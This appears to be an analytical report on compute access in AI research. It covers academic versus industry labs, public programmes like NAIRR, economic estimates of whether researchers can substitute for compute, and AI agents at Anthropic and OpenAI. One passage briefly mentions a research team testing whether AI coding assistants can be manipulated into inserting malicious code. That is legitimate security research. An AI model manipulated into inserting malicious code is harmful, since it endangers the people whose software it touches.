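University labs have lost the most ground in training large models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, the share produced by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Among 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, those with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as the others did. The causes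 included money and engineering support, since large clusters need specialists to keep them running and a PhD student often works alone or in a small team.

By 2025, universities had almost stopped producing notable models on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists one from academia, 87 from industry and five from collaborations between the two. Epoch AI compiles the list and selects models partly for state-of-the-art results, which favours developers who can afford large runs.

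Academia produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry produced 11%, according to Stanford HAI. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, though companies may be publishing less of their best work.

Papers that use more hardware tend to be cited only slightly more. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among those that reported their hardware in full, median capacity rose from 91 to 1,248 trillion operations per second, the latter equal to about four A100s. In 2025, only 12% used nine or more GPUs.

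Chen and colleagues compared hardware with citations for 2020–2023. Each year, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had at least 84% of the total capacity but no more than 32% of the citations. Among papers on the same topic from the same year, ten times the capacity was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher. Extra chips could still help a given team a lot, because researchers choose questions that suit their hardware and the citation data leave out studies that nobody could afford to run.

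### Where researchers move

Universities also lose people to the companies that have the chips. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Moves out of academia sped up around 2017, mostly among young researchers joining large, established companies. A researcher apparently had to earn $1.94 million to be among the best-paid 1% in industry, compared with $392,000 in academia.

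Researchers who left academia permanently published 65% fewer papers a year on average and filed many more patents. Universities therefore lose their labour and also learn less about their later findings. These figures don't show how much pay and compute each contributed to the researchers' decisions to leave, because large companies offer both.

The share of new graduates going to industry has been steadier. The Computing Research Association reports that 61.4% of new American computing PhDs with known jobs went to industry in 2025, compared with 60.4% in 2020. These figures cover all of computing and may hide a larger shift within AI. Some students leave before graduating. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) mentions one who left a Chicago PhD for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance.

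### Public computing programmes

In January 2024, the US government launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free access to computing, data and models from public agencies and companies. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide by UCR Research Computing for researchers at the University of California, Riverside, recommends the pilot for training jobs that need hundreds of A100 or H100 GPUs, and for credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent.

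The NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had pledged one million H100 hours to the pilot, about a third of the chip time for DeepSeek's V3. Divided equally among 900 recipients, that would be about 1,100 hours each, enough for one training run of Pythia-1B. Some teams can run much larger jobs because other donors also contribute and NAIRR does not share its capacity equally.

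In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run the permanent programme. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. The award is mainly for staff and services, since the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will lead the work, says it pays for "the organization, services and coordination" that connect researchers with computing (SDSC, 2026).

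Evidence on results consists mostly of counts and examples. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code, and a Cornell team that built a test in which models untie knots in a simulated rope. NSF says many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without NAIRR, but it does not compare them with applicants who were turned down. *After the Award* (2026), a study of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or compute, warns that even the counts can mislead, because an award may count as access when the researcher cannot activate the credits or use them with the necessary data.

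Public machines can also widen gaps between universities. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up 71% of users of NSF's shared computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time. Large proposals take staff time to prepare, and poorer universities have less of it.

Europe has many university clusters, but owning one does not guarantee much compute for AI. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found clusters at 55 of 64 German universities but only eight of 38 universities of applied sciences. Of the 87 clusters, 14 were among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and five of those relied mainly on GPUs. The UK's AI Research Resource has aims similar to NAIRR's.

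In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues found that Swiss universities would soon share 10,000 H100s, ten times the number a Swiss respondent had given them. If the whole cluster trained one model at the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved, it could repeat V3's final training run in about 12 days. A country can buy enough chips for its universities to train a large model, but every other group has to wait during the run.

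Besiroglu and colleagues would prioritize work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety, and models for rare languages or neglected tropical diseases. By the estimates above, many interpretability projects need little compute, so a public programme could fund hundreds of them for the price of one large training run.

### What open models make possible

Open models spare universities the cost of training their own. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open Llama models were the most widely used in the more recent papers they studied.

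Researchers need enough memory to run the models they download. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, more than eight H100s can hold. A group with four of these chips can download the model but cannot run it in the usual way, with all the parameters in GPU memory. NSF is funding the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service at Northeastern University that will let researchers examine the internal calculations of large models on a central cluster.

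Researchers can fine-tune an open model or study its behaviour, but to learn how different training text or a different design would have changed it, they have to train another model. They also may not know how the developer trained the original, because Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 came without training code.

### Scarcity and the choice of questions

Some academics see an advantage in having few chips. Allen and Taufer write that limited computing power has often led university researchers to ideas that others later scale up. Besiroglu and colleagues add that companies will spend heavily on small improvements in a well-explored area, while academics look for something new and so study more subjects. Barnett found that about half of 36 important innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, which supports this view because many university groups can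 get that many.

A shortage of chips can keep academics away from questions that suit them. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text. Researchers credited its success to a new training objective, until controlled experiments in 2023 showed that the objective contributed less than they had thought. University groups are well placed to run such checks, but many avoid pre-training experiments because of the cost.

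A shortage of money can also narrow the range of questions academics study. NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. Allen and Taufer warn that academics who need grants for promotion may choose whatever topics are fundable, which often means the same few national priorities.

The other objection is that a finding from small models may not hold in large ones, since some improvements depend on scale. A university can reduce this risk by testing several sizes and checking whether the effect grows or shrinks. Based on Khandelwal and colleagues' measurements, training the Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters once each on four A100s would take 104 days. Adding the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take another 170 days, and V3 used at least 180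 times as much compute as that model.

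## Estimating whether compute can replace researchers

A university group that cannot get more chips can often take on another student. How much research the student adds depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ), which is above 1 if the two are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements. σ would also help predict how far large laboratories could keep up their pace by adding researchers if their chip supply stopped growing. Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies.

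### Four companies over eleven years

The data cover DeepMind for 2014–2024, OpenAI for 2016–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and DeepSeek for 2023–2024. These periods total 25 company-years, but the main regressions use 27 observations.

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes operations and product staff |
| Wages | Company accounts for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job postings, salary websites, visa records and news for the rest | Heavy estimation outside the accounts |
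| Price of compute | Rental rates for the chips each company probably used | Guesswork about the mix of chips |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for the notable models of each year, added up | Repeats the previous year's figure when a company released no major model |
| Experimental compute | One third of training compute | Applies one company's ratio in one year to every company and year |

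The figure for experimental compute is the roughest. It comes from press reports on OpenAI's spending in 2024 and implies that experimental compute cost a third as much as final training runs. Epoch AI later estimated that it cost about nine times as much.

For each company and year, the researchers compared compute per employee with relative prices:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant for each company

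Here K is experimental compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Each company has its own constant, so the regression compares each company with itself over time. The estimate was σ = 2.58, so when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about 2.6%. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying data. The larger figure gives a 95% range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9, which is entirely above 1, where compute and researchers are substitutes.

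The alternative version replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. If T is the compute for training its models, that number is

E = xK/T,

where x reflects how well researchers can learn from small runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. The regression then includes training compute as well:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T + a constant for each company

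This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the larger standard error gives a 95% range of about −0.9 to 0.7, which includes zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

### Why the same data give both answers

For example, at a hypothetical company, pay stays level over a decade while the price of a FLOP falls by 90%. The company's training runs and experimental compute both grow 1,000-fold, while its staff grows fivefold.

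| | Counting compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | falls to a tenth | rises 100-fold |
| Amount per employee | rises 200-fold | falls to a fifth |
| Implied σ | ln 200 / ln 10 = 2.3 | ln 5 / ln 100 = 0.35 |

An experiment needs 1,000 times as many operations, each at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. In both columns, the compute bill grows 20 times faster than the wage bill. The company may have switched to compute because it had become cheap, or its researchers may have been unable to do without it even though it had become expensive.

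The choice between the two versions therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. The regression cannot settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on the number of experiments. They set K to one third of T for every company and year, so K/T never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the second equation, leaving only headcount to explain. If headcount had stayed constant, the method would have returned σ = 0 and a perfect fit, whatever the true value. The actual estimate is near zero and accounts for 98% of the variation, as one would expect when headcount varies much less than compute, so it is weak evidence that experiments and people are complements. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" because it treats the number of experiments as constant.

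The same problem weakens their argument against the first version. They reason that if that version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. But K is a fixed fraction of T, so adding T would generally change the estimate even if the first version were right. They do not choose between the versions in the paper, but in a public discussion of a draft they said they would choose the one with experiments if they had to, partly because of this argument, while admitting that the logic was far from airtight.

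### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with other samples and methods. The table gives standard errors in brackets, which account for errors in the data in every row except the last.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, compute | σ, experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
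| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A different calculation of compute prices moves the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes, though the paper describes the results as qualitatively similar. The range from 2020 onwards also includes 1. The finding that compute and people are substitutes therefore depends on a price series that already involves guesswork about which chips each company used.

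Another difficulty is that compute became cheaper over the same decade in which companies gained investors and learned that larger models perform better. Those changes also raised compute per employee. The regressions don't control for the calendar year, so the estimated effect of falling prices may include growth that had other causes. The last row is an attempt to deal with such problems by using skilled workers' wages in a company's home region as an instrument. These wages affect what the company has to pay, but presumably not how much research a chip can do. But they also tend to rise over time, so the instrument may not separate the effect of prices from that of everything else that was growing. With only four companies, standard errors clustered by company are also likely to be too small.

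### Hiring delays, discounts and the quality of staff

The regressions assume that companies chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff at the recorded prices. But a laboratory that doubles its staff every year pays for recruitment and training on top of wages, and a large buyer of chips may pay less than the listed rent. Suppose that, by the end of the decade, these extra costs double the invented company's true price of labour and a discount halves its price of compute. Labour then becomes 40 times more expensive relative to compute, instead of ten times, and the first version's σ falls from 2.3 to 1.4. In the discussion of the draft, the authors agreed that such costs could bias the result. They suggested controlling for the previous year's staff and said data on Nvidia's bulk discounts would help.

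Changes in staff quality also affect the estimate, because the model treats all employees as alike. If rapid hiring left the invented company's average employee half as productive for the same pay, σ would be 2.0, compared with 2.9 if they became twice as productive.

One reader doubted that companies were anywhere near the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its GPUs would multiply it by only 1.18. If so, the cheapest mix would involve spending about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute, but the reader put the actual ratio at 0.28, a ninefold gap. The authors replied that OpenAI's reported salaries and research compute gave a ratio of 0.7. That still leaves a 3.5-fold gap, and Epoch AI's fuller count of OpenAI's compute would widen it to 18-fold. Unless the guesses are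 badly wrong, companies were not minimising costs in the way the estimate requires.

Another reader calculated that the method gives OpenAI only about $30 million of experimental compute for 2024, although OpenAI spent at least $1 billion. The authors replied that a constant proportional error leaves σ unchanged, but the proportion has probably changed as laboratories have grown. If the invented company's experimental compute grew ten times more than the data show, σ would rise to 3.3 in the first version. In the second version, experiments per employee would double while their relative price rose 100-fold, and the model would not fit because no positive σ could produce that result.

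### Elasticities from other data

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give labour a much larger role. They model AI progress over several decades as

Y = A K^0.2 L^0.8,

where Y is output, A is productivity, K is computing hardware and L is the number of people in relevant jobs. They measure output by papers, patents, chess ratings, benchmark scores and an index that combines 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets. The exponent 0.8 is the share of income that American research organisations spend on pay. With it, a doubling of computing hardware every two years translates into a doubling of output every ten, which is about the rate at which papers and patents grew.

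The exponent of 0.8 measures how much output rises with more labour, not how easily labour replaces compute. The Cobb–Douglas function assumes that σ is 1, so a good fit to past growth cannot test that value. The exponent also comes from research organisations of every kind. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute at 59% to 75% of research spending at leading AI laboratories, which suggests a labour exponent of about one third. Ten times as much labour would multiply output by 6.3 with an exponent of 0.8, but by only 2.2 with an exponent of one third.

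Douglas and Verstyuk's hardware series is also weak because they assume that AI used a constant share of American computing. But Nvidia's revenue grew from the equivalent of 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. Their benchmark index doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the formula predicts. They note that faster growth in AI's own compute would improve the fit.

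Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* instead borrows a value of σ from manufacturing, using the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American factories. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, but adds two pieces of circumstantial evidence. First, experimental compute and AI software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that one depends on the other. Second, researchers have already automated much of their programming, first with software libraries and then with language models, without an explosion in scientific progress.

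*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar value, 0.61, but for how easily one research task can make up for another when AI can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the number does not measure whether people can replace that compute.

### A ceiling on what extra researchers can add

The manufacturing estimate would imply a severe limit. In the CES formula for research effort, σ = 0.7 corresponds to ρ of about −0.4. Suppose compute and labour start at one unit each, with equal weights:

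F = [0.5K^(−0.4) + 0.5L^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

As labour grows without limit, L^(−0.4) shrinks to zero. With compute fixed at one unit, what remains is

F = 0.5^(−2.5) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7.

So even an unlimited number of researchers could raise research effort only 5.7-fold. The table shows how the limit changes with ρ.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
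| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Where ρ falls between −0.4 and 0 makes little difference for a tenfold increase in labour but a very large difference for a 100,000-fold increase. No company has come close to an increase that large, and it would be conceivable only with AI agents.

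The ceiling also depends on the weight on compute. At ρ = −0.4, a weight of two thirds, close to compute's share of spending at AI laboratories, lowers the ceiling to 2.8, while Douglas and Verstyuk's weight of 0.2 would put it at 56. Any argument about how much researchers could achieve on fixed compute therefore has to account for both ρ and the weight, but the published debate has mostly concerned ρ.

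### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, argues that the manufacturing estimate is a poor guide. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI software ever faster without additional chips, and a low ceiling would cut this short.

In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes about twofold, whereas the ceiling concerns changes of many powers of ten. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms gradually invent new production methods that suit the inputs they have. A laboratory suddenly given many more researchers might be short of compute at first and then learn to use it more sparingly, though how long that would take is unknown.

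Factory data also cover the number of workers but not their ability. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, better researchers would push progress past the 5.7-fold ceiling without any more compute. But eight people's guesses about something no company has tried are weak evidence against any particular value of ρ.

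The argument about experiments is more fundamental because, if it is right, the supposedly fixed input can increase. With the same chips, researchers can run more experiments by choosing smaller ones, designing them better and stopping unpromising runs early. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The ceiling in the formula is proportional to K, so if K counts experiments and each needs a tenth of the compute, the ceiling rises from 5.7 to 57.

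This argument also affects the estimate of σ from company data. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rose 100-fold during the invented company's decade. Effective compute per employee then grew 20,000-fold while its price relative to wages fell 1,000-fold, which lowers the first version's σ from 2.3 to 1.4. In the discussion of the draft, the authors accepted that they had left out algorithmic progress and so understated how fast compute was becoming cheaper. The second version's estimate does not change, because better algorithms reduce the cost of experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

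How far researchers can shrink experiments depends on whether small runs predict the results of large ones. Many published innovations came from experiments that used little compute, but small tests can understate the benefit of methods that help more at larger scale.

Forethought also points out that laboratories can improve AI in several ways, such as extrapolating from small runs, collecting better data, or writing software that helps a finished model use tools and check its work. If even one of these needs little compute, researchers can concentrate on it. But a laboratory could exhaust the improvements that need no large experiments, and a shortage of compute would then limit progress again.

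Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1. This range is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a statistical estimate. It rests largely on the view that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. Someone who finds a maximum of 6 believable has little reason to accept the range.

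### Applying the ceiling to the past

Another objection is that a low σ fits badly with the history of AI. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, while the number of researchers at the frontier grew perhaps 1,000-fold. If ρ is −0.4 and compute and labour have equal weight today, the formula implies that ten times as many researchers in 2012 would have raised research effort by only 1.5%, and an unlimited number by 2.5%. That is hard to believe, because small teams were finding important methods on a few chips that year.

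Starting from equal weights in 2012 instead gives an equally strange result. Because compute has since grown so much faster than labour, more compute would now add almost nothing, and a company minimising its costs would spend about 1% of its research budget on compute. Laboratories actually spend most of their research money on compute and want more.

Both calculations assume that a FLOP was as useful for research in 2025 as in 2012. Defenders of a low σ can reply that the right input is again the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown far less than 100-million-fold, if at all. If that number stayed constant and crowding reduced the effective growth of labour to tenfold, then equal weights today imply that labour accounted for 72% of the value of research inputs in 2012. In that case, researchers were the scarcer input in 2012, which is believable, and more of them would have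 helped a great deal.

Forethought answers that if this version were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there is enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet progress has not obviously slowed. But a single company can keep its number of experiments constant by spending more. Suppose it runs 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of its largest training run. When that run costs $1 million, the experiments cost $500,000 in total, and when it costs $100 million, they cost $50 million. Even if experiments were essential, progress could continue at the same pace for as long as the budget kept growing, so the past decade cannot show what would happen if that growth stopped.

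Epoch AI's later position does not depend on a hard ceiling. Ho and Whitfill consider the case of σ = 1, where extra labour always helps. They note that compute's share of about two thirds leaves labour with an exponent of only one third, so a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort tenfold, compared with 32-fold if labour and compute had equal weights. The one-third exponent cuts their estimates of the returns to AI-only research by a factor of three, which puts all of them below the level at which progress would keep accelerating on fixed compute.

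Epoch AI and Forethought are closer than their argument over ρ suggests. Epoch AI calls an explosion driven by software alone unlikely by default but does not rule it out. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements will at some point raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, and says it is hard to know whether it and Epoch AI disagree on the conclusion.

### Replacing the formula

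The CES formula describes what one period's compute and labour can produce together. It contains nothing about how this period's discoveries affect the next. Some critics therefore propose describing the whole process with a formula in which ideas get harder to find and each improvement makes the existing inputs more effective:

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) (A^γ K)^a (A^δ L)^b

Here A is algorithmic quality, θ sets the overall speed, and a and b give the importance of compute and labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The exponents γ and δ measure how much algorithmic improvements raise the effectiveness of each unit of compute and labour, respectively. With K and L fixed, the percentage growth of A speeds up if γa + δb is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

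This lets a laboratory with a fixed number of chips do more research every year, which a CES function with fixed inputs cannot represent. But the formula multiplies powers of K and L together, which is the Cobb–Douglas form, so it assumes that σ is 1 and doesn't test whether labour can replace compute. A formula of this kind can contain a CES function instead, as Whitfill and Wu's model does. Both versions require an estimate of β, and the data on research effort and algorithmic progress are no better than the data on σ.

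Ho and Whitfill describe another alternative, by the economist Phil Trammell, which deals with the fact that some research has to happen in sequence. In the standard formulas, a sufficiently large number of researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Trammell applies the CES form to algorithmic quality and research effort R. A simple formula of this type is

dA/dt = [cA^ρ + dR^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0,

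where c and d are constants. However large R becomes, dA/dt cannot exceed c^(1/ρ) × A, so algorithms can improve by at most a fixed percentage per day. This seems more realistic, but the formula is also harder to estimate.

### Measuring σ by experiment

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the improvements they find. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

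A rough design for such a trial would give 21 pairs of doctoral students six chips per pair for six months, and another 21 pairs 60 chips per pair. Two students cost about $100,000 a year, roughly the same as renting six chips at $2 an hour. With equal weights, ten times the compute should multiply a team's research effort by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 if σ is 2. If teams given the same resources typically differ in their results by a factor of about 2.7, 42 teams would be just enough to tell these two values apart with reasonable confidence. The chips would cost about $12 million and the students $2 million. Distinguishing σ = 0.8 from σ = 1, which is closer to what is actually disputed, would take far more teams.

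The organisers would also need a way to score the results, such as the compute each new method saves at a fixed level of performance. Six months may be too short for teams to adapt how they work to the chips they have, in which case the trial would understate long-run σ. Students working on small models might also find methods that fail in large ones.

Open-source software offers cheaper evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measures research effort on Stockfish, a chess program, by the number of tests its developers run on proposed changes. The developers log these tests and estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Comparing the number of tests with the time developers spent on each proposal could show whether more thought reduces the number of tests needed, at least for a chess program.

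Better disclosure by companies would also help. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish what share of their research spending goes to people, data, experimental compute and running AI agents. With several years of such figures, estimates could use measurements instead of the fixed one-third ratio. The figures wouldn't show whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest investigating that by testing how well methods from small training runs work in large ones, but few organisations have enough compute to do this at the scale of a frontier training run.

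## AI agents as research staff: when labour is bought with compute

Estimates of how easily compute replaces researchers treat the two as separate purchases. With AI agents they overlap, because a laboratory can get more research labour by running more copies of a model. This uses inference compute, and the chips running the agents are unavailable for experiments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at customer prices. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million at the 90th percentile. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at OpenAI at about $350,000. The agents probably cost OpenAI less to run than customers would pay, but if customers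 are waiting for the chips, the customer price is close to the opportunity cost.

### Splitting 100 units of compute

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute, a fixed human staff, and research effort of

F = x^0.6 × y^0.4, with x + y = 100,

where x is the compute for experiments and y the compute for agents. At the best split, one more unit adds as much to research effort in either use:

0.6/x = 0.4/y.

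This gives 60 units for experiments and 40 for agents. Small departures from this split lower research effort only slightly. An even split lowers it by 2%, and giving agents only 20 units lowers it by 10%. Giving them a single unit lowers it by 69%.

Now suppose a new model does ten times as much work per unit of compute. In this Cobb–Douglas formula, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, research effort rises by a factor of 10^0.4, or 2.5, and the best split stays at 60 and 40. If experiments and agents are complements, better agents help less. For a CES formula that starts from the same 60–40 split, agents that do q times as much work per unit multiply research effort by

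[0.6 + 0.4 q^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)).

The table gives this gain, with the best number of units for agents in brackets.

| Work per unit of agent compute | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 (40) | 1.3 (32) | 1.25 (25) |
| 10 times | 2.5 (40) | 1.9 (17) | 1.6 (6) |
| 100 times | 6.3 (40) | 2.4 (6) | 1.7 (1) |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2.8 | 1.7 |

In the last column, each experiment needs a fixed amount of agents' work. Agents that are ten times better can support all the experiments with 6 units of compute, so the laboratory moves the other 34 to experiments, which grow from 60 units to 94. Research effort grows in the same proportion. Even perfect agents could free only 40 units.

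No laboratory has published its split. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. Better agents alone would not raise their share in any column of the table. The growth could mean that agents and experiments are substitutes. It could also mean that agents had become able to do new kinds of work, which would raise their weight in the formula, or that staff were still learning to use them.

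Chips can move between uses quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of its compute for AI research and development and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If the second total is part of the first, the AI-driven share of compute was about twice as high for safety work as for the company's research and development overall. Anthropic did not say how large the AI-driven total was.

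### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

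Anthropic calculated the index by sorting its model research into 378 task categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far Claude had automated it, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that laboratories have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The weights may also distort later editions. If they are based on current staff time, a task that agents take over would drop out of the index once staff stopped spending time on it.

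In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most, or nearly six for each of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed at the end of September. An internal study that Anthropic published on 16 October gives a better idea of how agents spend their time. Their combined hours first exceeded staff hours in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

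Agent hours measure time spent computing and using tools, not how much useful work resulted, as *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out. An hour an agent spends on a wrong approach counts the same as an hour in which it finds an error in a training run.

Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main programs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. People now have to review all that code, and review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, the engineer works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Longer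 reviews would reduce the gain further.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

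At OpenAI, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase came from agents.

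Ramez Naam is more sceptical in his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interpreting OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July. Even if OpenAI is right, a higher success rate on individual tasks does not necessarily make research faster overall, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

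Anthropic made its strongest statement in a filing to investors on 2 November. According to Rijo, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning is based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, and it appears among the risk factors, where a company has a legal reason to mention things that may not happen.

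### An outside estimate of the speed-up

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey on the use of AI gave little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge the effects of using AI accurately. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

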